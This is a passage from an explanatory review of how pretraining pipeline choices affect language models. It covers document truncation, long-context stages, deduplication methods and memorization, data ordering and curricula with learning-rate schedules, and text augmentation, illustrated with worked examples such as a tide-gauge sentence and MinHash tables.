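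Cuts have little effect on headings as a cue. In Freeburg's narrative sample, a new section begins every 3,078 tokens on average, so most windows contain a section boundary and its heading. A cue that appears only at the start of a document is much more easily lost. *Moby-Dick* fills 35 windows, and only the first contains the opening. If the preface to a book that long warns that the narrator is unreliable, the model has to predict almost all of the book without the warning.

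This follows from the length of the book, not from the gap between 0.033 and 0.888, which concerns symbols that recur throughout the text. Freeburg's tests also used finished models. Training models on the same books with and without headings would show whether the format changes what they learn, but Freeburg has only designed that experiment and estimated its cost.

### Rules, promises and later conduct

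Some of the patterns that matter most for behavior could span long stretches of text. A handbook may state a rule about accepting gifts and apply it to a difficult case many pages later. A character may make a promise in one chapter and keep it ten chapters later. The chapters of *Moby-Dick* average about 2,000 tokens, so at that length the promise and the conduct it explains would be about 20,000 tokens apart, too far to fit in the same 8,192-token window.

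If truncation removes a character's promise but keeps their later conduct, a model has to predict that conduct from the character's recent actions, the mood of the scene or what people usually do. Training on many such fragments might teach the model to give less weight to earlier commitments and more to the immediate situation, though this is only a hypothesis.

The effect may be modest, partly because authors remind readers of important promises. In the process Ding and colleagues analyzed, later copies made up for much of the missing source. Many short documents also state a rule and apply it within a few hundred tokens. A model could learn from those that commitments matter, then apply that knowledge over longer distances.

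Nobody seems to have measured how far apart rules and their applications usually are in training data, or whether separating them changes how a model behaves. Ettinger and colleagues studied long-range dependence more broadly. They ran an existing model on 10 billion tokens of long documents and identified the tokens that became much easier to predict with 128,000 tokens of context than with 4,000. Removing documents where such tokens were rare or close together worked no better than a simple filter based on how well a document compresses. Their measure also treats all long-range dependence alike, so a surname from an earlier chapter could count as much as someone keeping an earlier promise.

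### What long-context training restores

Training on longer sequences later on reunites some of these passages. After pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection trained it on 850 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000 tokens and another 100 billion in sequences of about 512,000, long enough to hold all of *Moby-Dick*. For these stages, Reflection also switched to a form of best-fit packing and left out any document that didn't fit.

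These stages are short. The stage with the longest sequences accounts for about 0.4% of Beam's training tokens up to that point. Freeburg calculates that four other model families, including Llama 3 and Olmo 3, processed over 95% of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

The kind of text matters too. Only about a third of the data in *Olmo 3*'s long-context stage came from the collection of long documents, because a larger share had lowered scores on short tasks. Freeburg notes that this collection consists almost entirely of scientific PDFs. Training on it would therefore let the model see many definitions together with their later uses, but few stories in which a character makes a promise and later acts on it.

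A late stage could still have more influence than its size suggests, especially if the model already knows how to use context and only has to apply that skill over longer distances. The improved scores on long inputs are consistent with this, but those benchmarks mainly test whether a model can find and combine information, not whether it acts on a commitment made 20,000 tokens earlier.

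## Deduplication: how often the same content returns

Deduplication affects how many times a passage appears in training, while packing and truncation affect what surrounds it each time. If the pipeline keeps both the tide-gauge article and its retelling, the model trains on the same facts twice but on each wording only once.

A stricter pipeline would remove the retelling too, which would save some computation but leave only one wording of the facts.

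### What counts as a duplicate

Exact-substring deduplication looks for long strings that occur word for word in more than one place and keeps one occurrence. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) set the minimum length at 50 tokens. To avoid comparing every pair of documents, they join the whole collection into one string and alphabetically sort all its suffixes (the text from each position to the end). Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same string next to each other. The sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana".

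Near-duplicate deduplication compares whole documents by the short word sequences they share and keeps one document from each similar group. Semantic deduplication compares texts by meaning. It uses a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and removes texts whose embeddings are too close. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, uses both methods. It first runs MinHash, a near-duplicate method. Because MinHash misses paraphrases, a semantic pass then removes any claim whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.70, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

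Suppose a collection already contains "The gauge measures the tide every hour", and that exact matching requires all seven words. The three methods would probably treat a second sentence like this:

| Second sentence | Exact-substring | MinHash | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge measures the tide every hour. | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| The gauge measures the tide every day. | Keep | Remove | Remove |
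| Each hour an instrument records the sea level. | Keep | Keep | Remove |

The middle sentence contradicts the original, so the looser methods can remove a disagreement along with the repetition.

### MinHash on two sentences

MinHash estimates a measure of similarity called the Jaccard index, which is the number of word sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. With two-word sequences, the first two sentences share five of seven pairs, all except "every hour" and "every day", so their index is 5/7, or 0.71.

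Comparing full sets for billions of documents would take too long. MinHash therefore computes a random-looking hash for every word pair and keeps only the smallest one for each text. It repeats this with several hash functions:

| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gauge | both | 41 | 35 | 66 | 20 |
| gauge measures | both | 17 | 90 | 38 | 54 |
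| measures the | both | 88 | 24 | 81 | 33 |
| the tide | both | 52 | 77 | 9 | 68 |
| tide every | both | 63 | 58 | 50 | 85 |
| every hour | "hour" sentence | 29 | 11 | 73 | 47 |
| every day | "day" sentence | 70 | 46 | 27 | 92 |
| **Smallest, "hour" sentence** | | 17 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| **Smallest, "day" sentence** | | 17 | 24 | 9 | 20 |

The smallest numbers match for three of the four functions, which gives an estimate of 0.75. This works because each of the seven pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two sentences' smallest numbers match exactly when that pair is one of the five they share.

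To find candidates quickly, software groups the smallest numbers into $r$ buckets of $b$ numbers each and flags two documents if any whole bucket agrees. For documents with Jaccard index $s$, this happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^b)^r$$

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web collection, uses 14 buckets of 8 numbers and sequences of five words. With these settings, the filter flags about 5% of document pairs with an index of 0.5, 63% at 0.71 and 92% at 0.8. The sentence about an instrument shares no word pair with the original, so its index is zero and no setting would flag it.

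### Copies and paraphrases

An exact copy keeps everything constant, including the wording, while a paraphrase keeps only the meaning constant. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, offer a simple way to express the difference. They split the gradient, the correction to the parameters that a document calls for, into three parts:

$$g=\mu+\delta+\xi$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all documents, $\delta$ is common to all texts with the same meaning, and $\xi$ belongs to one particular wording. Training on $k$ exact copies multiplies every part by $k$. With $k$ paraphrases, the meaning part still grows by a factor of $k$, but the wording parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum grows only by about $\sqrt{k}$. Nine paraphrases would then strengthen the meaning ninefold and the wording threefold. (This treats the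 parameters as fixed, although they change at every step, and real paraphrases share some of their words.)

Removing exact copies should make a model less likely to recite its training text. Removing paraphrases might also remove the variation that helps a model separate what a text means from how it is worded. The second claim is a hypothesis with much less evidence than the first.

### How much deduplication reduces recitation

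Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a web collection in which one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. For the model trained on the original collection, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to a string of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicates from the collection before training reduced this share to 0.19%, and removing exact repeated substrings reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model or better.

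The rate at which a model reproduces a training sequence rises faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. They also found that deduplication reduced the amount of training text a model emitted by a factor of about 20. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a smaller effect from deduplication. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies, exact deduplication lowered the share the model had memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%.

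These reductions of roughly ten, twenty and three times all come from the models that Lee and colleagues trained, so they are different measurements of the same experiment, not three independent confirmations.

*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, seems to give repetition a smaller role, but its result doesn't show what would have happened if the pipeline had removed the copies. It reports that for text a 12-billion-parameter model had already memorized, the memorization score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions went from 0 to 60. The researchers had selected these samples for their high scores, and the score cannot exceed 1, so it had little room to rise.

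A better reason to doubt deduplication comes from Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They invented sequences of 100 tokens, added each one to the training data together with altered versions of it, and continued the training of four existing models. Then they measured how well the model's probabilities revealed that it had trained on the original sequence, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. For GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, one altered version was worth this much:

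| Altered version | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A sequence with 15 random words reinforced the memory more than any of the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases preserved the meaning. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording also reinforced it more. GPT-4o's kept 73 of the 100 tokens on average, and Llama's kept 37. So verbatim memory seems to depend mainly on shared wording, and removing true paraphrases would do little to reduce it.

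Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues took sequences with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a collection whose makers had already removed similar documents. They estimate that each sequence also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French towns that differ in little more than the name. Removing exact 50-token matches would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Many near-copies can therefore survive standard filters, but these numbers don't describe typical text, because the researchers chose heavily repeated sequences and scanned only 5% of the collection.

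### What repetition costs

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on data that was 90% unique and 10% repeated, and varied how often the repeated part appeared. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, which left it hardly better than a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating more text fewer times did less damage, as did repeating less text many more times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks between these extremes because the model can memorize the repeated text but has to use much of its capacity to do so.

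Repeated data did the most damage to models' ability to copy from context. The test for this was a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in the model's input, where each repetition should make the next one easier to predict. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models did only as well on this test as models with a third of their parameters. On ordinary new text, the damage was equivalent to losing at most 15% of their parameters. Induction heads, which are attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, also deteriorated.

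That is arguably a change in behavior as well as in skill, since the model makes less use of the text in its context. Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on truncated documents.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the amount of training matched to each model's size. Intermediate numbers of repetitions again did the most damage. A 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repetitions and a 344-million-parameter model with about 155. At that point, the larger model had the same loss as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. Its loss was only a few percent higher than it would have been without repetition, but at that stage of training even small improvements take a lot of computation.

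If the trend continued, the worst number of repetitions for a 7-billion-parameter model would be about eight. But such a model is 20 times the size of any that Chudnovsky and colleagues trained, and they warn against taking the formula literally for very large models, where it eventually predicts less than one repetition.

### When repeated text helps

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories that each appeared once and 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. The model memorized the 100 stories almost perfectly, but it also predicted new stories better than a model trained without them.

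The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Chudnovsky and colleagues replaced new text with repeated text within a fixed training budget, while Ghosal and colleagues compared repeating stories with leaving them out. Repeating text can therefore be worse than adding new text but better than leaving the repeated text out.

Larger models trained mostly on web text also predicted new stories better when a small set of stories was repeated than when each story was used once. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight that repetition gave to a rare kind of text, so the improvement is partly due to the kind of content repeated.

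They also test whether the benefit depends on memorizing the wording. They reserve some of the network's neurons and activate the same subset of them each time a given document appears. Wording specific to that document tends to accumulate in those neurons, because training on other documents disturbs them less. After training, they delete all the reserved neurons. In the larger models, this closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones, while the model kept most or all of the benefit of repetition. So a model can learn something general from an exact copy, and at least part of its memory for the wording can be separated from that general learning.

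Some memorization may be unavoidable, though. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained existing models for repeated epochs on artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a string as memorized only if the model predicted it better than it ever could have by learning the language from the other strings. Models had always memorized some strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones. Memorization fell and learning became more even when a string was temporarily used less often after the model had learned it. This method adjusts the number of repetitions to what the model has already learned, which ordinary deduplication does not do.

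There is less evidence about repetition in post-training. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes two ways to handle email addresses that recur in fine-tuning data. One removes the examples that contain them, and the other reduces the duplication but keeps the dataset at its original size. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of code generation in which most of what a model had memorized during fine-tuning persisted through reinforcement learning, with little sign that models memorized the reinforcement-learning data itself.

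### Do paraphrases teach the meaning?

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) comes close to directly testing the hypothesis about paraphrases. It compares repeated training on the same text with training on paraphrases of it. With exact repetition, performance improved for about 20 exposures and then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With paraphrases, performance kept improving through about 40 exposures. Only models with at least 7 billion parameters benefited from paraphrasing, and it was slightly harmful at 1 billion.

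This looks like good support, but the advantage of paraphrasing depended on the batch size. With 256 sequences per batch, exact repetition did almost as well as paraphrasing on questions that required inference, and it did better than paraphrasing on factual recall in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The paper's explanation is that larger batches mix in more general text at each update, which also limits overfitting.

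For the inference questions, unrelated text could mostly replace the paraphrases. Much of the paraphrases' benefit therefore seems to come from preventing overfitting, at least in this setup, rather than from showing which parts of a text are wording and which are meaning. The experiment also added paraphrases written by a language model, whereas semantic deduplication removes naturally occurring ones, which may vary in more ways.

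Paraphrases, including translations, probably act more like copies as models improve. Kazdan and colleagues compared the gradients for English texts with the gradients for machine translations of them. In weak models, the gradients for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts, because the gradients mostly reflected the language. In more capable models, the gradients for a text and its translation were clearly more similar.

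They also derive how much independent information remains. If a model trains on $n$ documents that express $K$ equally common meanings, the effective number of documents is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, after removing the part common to all documents. With 1,000 documents and 100 meanings, the effective number is about 500 if $\rho$ is 0.1 and about 170 if $\rho$ is 0.5. The same collection becomes more redundant as the model improves.

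Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so their training experiments used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they acknowledge is a worst case. Their results therefore don't establish that large models need aggressive semantic deduplication. A high $\rho$ means that paraphrases strengthen the same meaning, which is wasteful if the model has already learned it and useful if it hasn't.

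Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of paraphrases on verbatim memory, because the two studies measured different things. Two texts can push a model toward the same meaning without helping it recite either one. Shilov and colleagues also used fairly small models and say that larger ones trained from scratch might behave differently.

### The weight of widely copied text

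Without deduplication, a license that appears on 10,000 pages counts 10,000 times as much in training as a passage of the same length that appears once. After exact-substring deduplication, the two count equally.

However, the filters can leave short copied passages in place. Suppose a website's code of conduct is 300 tokens long and 10,000 other sites have copied it. Exact-substring deduplication would leave one copy. A 12-token disclaimer advising readers to consult a doctor is below the 50-token minimum, so it would stay on all 10,000 pages as long as the text around it varied. The training data would then contain the disclaimer in thousands of contexts but only one copy of the longer text, which might explain why caution is appropriate.

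Removing near-duplicates would also reduce the share of news in a mixed collection. Lee and colleagues classified 13.6% of the examples in a news collection as near-duplicates, compared with 3.0% in C4 and 0.4% in Wikipedia. News sites often publish the same agency report with a different opening line.

The number of copies can also be useful. *FineWeb2* removes duplicates but records how many there were, and uses those counts to decide which documents to repeat. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes another compromise, SoftDedup, which gives duplicated text less weight instead of deleting it.

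Lee and colleagues also warn that removing repeated strings could strip the attribution from a quotation and leave the quotation itself, because text giving attribution often recurs across documents. A politician's claim would then appear as a plain statement. If this happened often, it might weaken the difference between reporting a view and asserting it, but they did not test for this.

These experiments measure copying, knowledge and prediction, so they provide no direct evidence that deduplication changes a model's dispositions, such as how readily it adds warnings or defers to authority. To test this with the disclaimer example, researchers could train two models on the same documents, removing repeated disclaimers of every length from only one model's data, and give both the same post-training. If the copies matter, the models should differ in how often they add warnings when answering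 questions that don't call for them.

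## Ordering: when each document is seen

Ordering determines when the model trains on each copy of a text that deduplication leaves in the data. In the tide-gauge example, shuffling could put the correction long before the mistake. A language model doesn't receive the step number as an input, so order can affect it only because each update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced.

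Most pipelines shuffle their documents, so a document's position in training is unrelated to its subject, source or quality. A curriculum instead orders documents by some property, such as difficulty. A staged mixture orders them more coarsely, by changing the proportions of different kinds of documents between stages. If all the mathematical documents come in the last tenth of training, whatever the model learns from them will still be recent when training ends.

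### How much a late example counts

The effect of timing depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Take a model with a single parameter $w$, and let the example at step $t$ pull it toward the value $x_t$ with learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,w_t+\eta_t x_t$$

After the last step, that example's share in the result is

$$\eta_t\prod_{s>t}(1-\eta_s)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the last example has a share of 0.1 and the one ten steps earlier has 0.035, because every update overwrites a tenth of what came before. If two documents disagree about a year, the later one has more influence. But most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end. If it falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 steps, the examples with the largest share come about 316 steps before the end, and the last few have almost none. If it falls as $1/t$, every example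 has the same share, so order makes no difference.

Documents overwrite each other much more slowly in a real network because most of them don't conflict, but the pattern is similar. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tests finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. Models trained with a constant or mildly reduced learning rate had strongly overfitted to the end of the data. Models whose learning rate fell to zero did best on batches from slightly before the end.

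*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests where in training to put high-quality data. Each run inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of training. The best place was where the finished model had the lowest loss on the ordinary batches from that part of training, which can be well before the end if the learning rate drops in steps.

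### Selection, order and learning rate

A typical midtraining stage brings in new documents, puts them last and lowers the learning rate while the model trains on them. If the model improves, any of these changes could be responsible. The table shows how an experimenter could separate their effects, using mathematics as an example.

| Change to the training run | Documents | Order | Learning rate when the mathematics arrives |
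|---|---|---|---|
| Replace some web pages with mathematics, spread evenly | Changes | Same | Same |
| Move the mathematics to the end, constant learning rate | Same | Changes | Same |
| Move the mathematics to the end, falling learning rate | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Keep the order but stop lowering the learning rate | Same | Same | Changes |

Changing when documents appear in training is a pipeline choice, whereas replacing them is a content choice. The learning rate is neither, but it affects how much the order of documents matters.

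### Sorting text from easy to hard

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested curricula by training more than 200 models, most with 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. It scored texts by six measures of difficulty, including length, readability and variety of vocabulary. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it can't explain the results.

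In the simplest experiment, all models trained on the same 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard. Most of the sorted runs led for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then their lead narrowed. The run sorted by vocabulary did best. Its best checkpoint scored 1.8% higher than the shuffled run's best and took about 18% fewer steps to reach.

However, a checkpoint partway through a sorted run has trained only on the easier texts, so its lead could come from selection. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three curricula that had peaked early. They took the data each model had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary random baseline, so leaving out the hardest text accounts for part of the gain. But the same data worked better in its original order. (The comparison slightly favors the curriculum, because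 the cutoff was the point where the sorted run happened to score highest.)

The vocabulary-sorted model and the shuffled baseline were also both trained further on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. When this training started from the end of the sorted run, so that both models had seen the same data in total, the sorted model's peak score was 2.6% higher than the baseline's. In the one-parameter model, that much further training would have erased any difference.

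Some of their other curricula change selection as well as order. One takes about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the texts and less than 1% from the easiest, so its results aren't evidence about order alone.

### Longer runs and larger models

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia research models on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into sequences once and changed only their order. One order was random, and the others were sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency, or by variety of verbs.

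To compare training runs that used different data orders, one study computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that divides training into phases. The smallest networks, with 14 million parameters, went through the same phases under every order but spent different amounts of time in each. The phases are coarse, so two networks could go through the same ones and still behave differently.

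They did differ on some grammar tests. The table gives accuracy at the end of training for two of the tests with the largest differences.

| Test | Order | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with a missing object | Random | 42.4% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| | By variety of verbs | 54.6% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Phrases such as "at most two" | Random | 61.9% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
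| | By word frequency | 35.5% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |

The gaps are large in the small models and mostly gone at 410 million parameters. Some may be noise, since on another grammar test, models trained in order of word frequency scored 70.0% at 31 million parameters, 26.6% at 70 million and 71.7% at 160 million.

With random order, gradients were noisier in the smallest models, and the output layer deteriorated late in training in models of up to 160 million parameters. Sorting reduced both problems. The direction of sorting also mattered. A 31-million-parameter model lost much of its accuracy advantage when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the ordering by verb variety. These differences shrank as models got larger, and a limited comparison at 1 billion parameters followed the same trend.

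Even when the documents are the same, it isn't clear that difficulty was the cause. Sorting by word frequency also changed the order of subjects, moving programming code toward the beginning and general web pages toward the end.

Other evidence also suggests that the broad course of training is stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares 160-million-parameter Pythia runs that differ only in data order. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage were much the same across runs, although order may cause somewhat more variation than the random starting weights. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn test examples in roughly the same sequence even when the training mixture changes.

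Model size alone doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their 3-billion-parameter model still gained 2.0% when they trained it on a curriculum and then on shuffled text. But their runs were much shorter, and their learning rate never fell, whereas Pythia's standard schedule lowers it over training.

### How a falling learning rate weakens a curriculum

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested how the learning rate affects the benefit of sorting data by quality. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality using a classifier's scores. With a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text. When the learning rate fell to 1/300 of its peak, as in their standard schedules,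 most or all of this advantage disappeared.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of test, because the held-out text was high-quality and the sorted runs ended on similar text. As a check, the table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout | 49.13% | 49.73% |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56% | 50.34% |
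| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94% | 50.95% |

The main purpose of lowering the learning rate is to reduce noise in the parameters. Averaging checkpoints also does this, but it keeps the late updates large, and sorting helped most in that setup. The small gain in the first row doesn't fit the explanation well, because the learning rate is also low at the end there.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports an even clearer interaction between data order and learning rate. The experiments continued training a 630-million-parameter model on the same web text and mathematics, with the mathematics either in one block at the end or mixed with web text earlier. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics. When the learning rate was constant, the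 block at the end gave the lower loss, so neither order is better in general.

The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. Across 19 sets of runs, including some with a larger model of a different design, it was best to lower the rate over the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematics. An accompanying theory suggests that this works because large updates let the model learn more from the new data and small updates at the end remove noise.

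The experiments in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) fit this pattern. Adding more curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along. Zhu, Wang and colleagues changed the batch size instead in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026). Smaller batches give more updates for the same text. While midtraining a 15-billion-parameter model, they reduced the batch size when the better data arrived and raised it again at the end, which improved average accuracy by 1.7 points over a standard schedule.

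All of these results are losses or benchmark scores measured right after that stage, and later training can change which schedule is best. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that models did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had not decayed during pretraining.

### When only the order changes

Order can also change what a model memorizes. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on data containing 64 canaries, which are invented secrets planted in the data to measure memorization. Each canary last appeared about 95% of the way through fine-tuning. The experimenters then moved the last appearances of a separate group of 64 canaries to either 90% or 99%. This changed how strongly the model memorized the original canaries, although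 their positions and the total data stayed the same.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a small artificial task. LeDoux trained a two-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The training data was 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and LeDoux varied only their order.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs |
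|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| New random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

LeDoux's explanation starts from two consecutive updates. If the model trains on batch A and then on batch B, the second gradient is approximately

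$$\nabla L_B(\theta)-\eta\,H_B(\theta)\,\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

where $H_B$ describes how the gradient for B changes as the parameters move. The second term depends on which batch came first. With a new shuffle every epoch, these terms point in different directions and mostly cancel over time. With a repeated order, they can add up.

The network solved the task by representing numbers as combinations of waves. In the run sorted by remainders, the main wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. The frequency was the same for every random seed LeDoux tested, so the network learned information from the order of the examples that was not in any single example.

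The task unusually favors this effect, as LeDoux acknowledges. Almost any fixed order of these numbers contains some wave pattern that helps with the addition, and there is no reason to expect the same of web pages. The effect was also small when data were plentiful. On an easier version with 26.5% of all pairs, fixed orders needed 230 epochs and fresh shuffles needed 253. A fixed order also puts the same examples in the same batch every epoch, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of batch order from the effect of batch composition. Pretraining runs that last a single epoch also don't repeat an order.

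### A readable trace of training order

In ordinary pretraining, it is hard to know when a model last trained on a particular fact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) therefore trained a model on facts in a known order. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one, so that the model couldn't recognize anyone from pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, for five epochs each. The groups contained the same kinds of questions and differed only in when the model trained on them.

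Afterwards, they asked the model what each invented name meant, a question that was not in the fine-tuning data, and recorded the model's internal activity. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activity for the six groups lay along a line in the order the model had trained on them.

They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that take this activity as input, to distinguish names in the first group from names in the last. The probes were more than 90% accurate on names they had not trained on. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

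Mixing the data afterwards was less effective. After 30 more epochs of training on all the groups together, the probes still distinguished the first group from the last about 63% of the time. Training on the mixed data rewarded neither keeping the distinction nor removing it.

This trace reflects how much the model trained on a group as well as when, so it isn't a precise timestamp. Training the model again on one of the earlier groups moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it in that direction. Recency alone can't explain the 63%, since by then the model had trained on every group equally recently.

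Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probes were only detecting that the model is more confident about newer names. When they matched the groups on several measures of confidence and internal activity, the probes remained well above chance at most positions in the text. Simple versions of this explanation therefore fail, though the researchers don't rule out a subtler form of confidence. The main result also held for Qwen2.5 models, and probes reached about 85% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

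A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. To test whether a model could use it, the researchers fine-tuned one that had been trained in two stages to say which stage a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on names left out of the fine-tuning. But it had to learn the task from labeled examples, and the researchers do not claim that models ordinarily use the signal. A stronger test would be to train a model on contradictory facts at different stages, then alter its activity along the recency direction and measure whether its answers change.

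The mixing results suggest that the timing of shuffling matters. If every document on a subject arrives in one late stage, the model has seen all of them equally recently, and paraphrasing them wouldn't change this. Spreading the documents through training from the start would vary how recently the model saw them. Mixing them into later training would probably only weaken the trace of when they were seen.

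## Augmentation: rewriting, reordering and masking text

Augmentation alters a document's text, while reordering a collection only affects when a model trains on each document. The table shows five kinds of alteration applied to the same two sentences.

| Alteration | Result | What stays constant | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ada Holt built the tide gauge. She came from Leith. | | |
| Paraphrase | Ada Holt constructed the instrument that measures the tide. She was a native of Leith. | Meaning | Wording |
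| Sentence permutation | Ada Holt came from Leith. She built the tide gauge. | Facts | Their sequence |
| Reversal | The tide gauge was the work of Ada Holt. Leith was her home town. | Relation | Its direction |
| Masking | Ada Holt ____ the tide gauge. She came from ____. | Text to restore | Which tokens the model predicts, and from what |
| Source label | From a local history magazine: Ada Holt built the tide gauge. She came from Leith. | Text | Whether its origin is explicit |

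An alteration can also unintentionally leave features of the text unchanged. In the paraphrase, for instance, the name still comes before the gauge, and this order matters a great deal.

### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether varied text helps a model use what it has memorized. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per fact: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. Software picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

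They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and asked it the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on the second half's biographies, but not on questions and answers about them.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
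| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row failed even though it had memorized the facts. During pretraining, it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy, and it could learn the practice questions almost perfectly. A 682-million-parameter model also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

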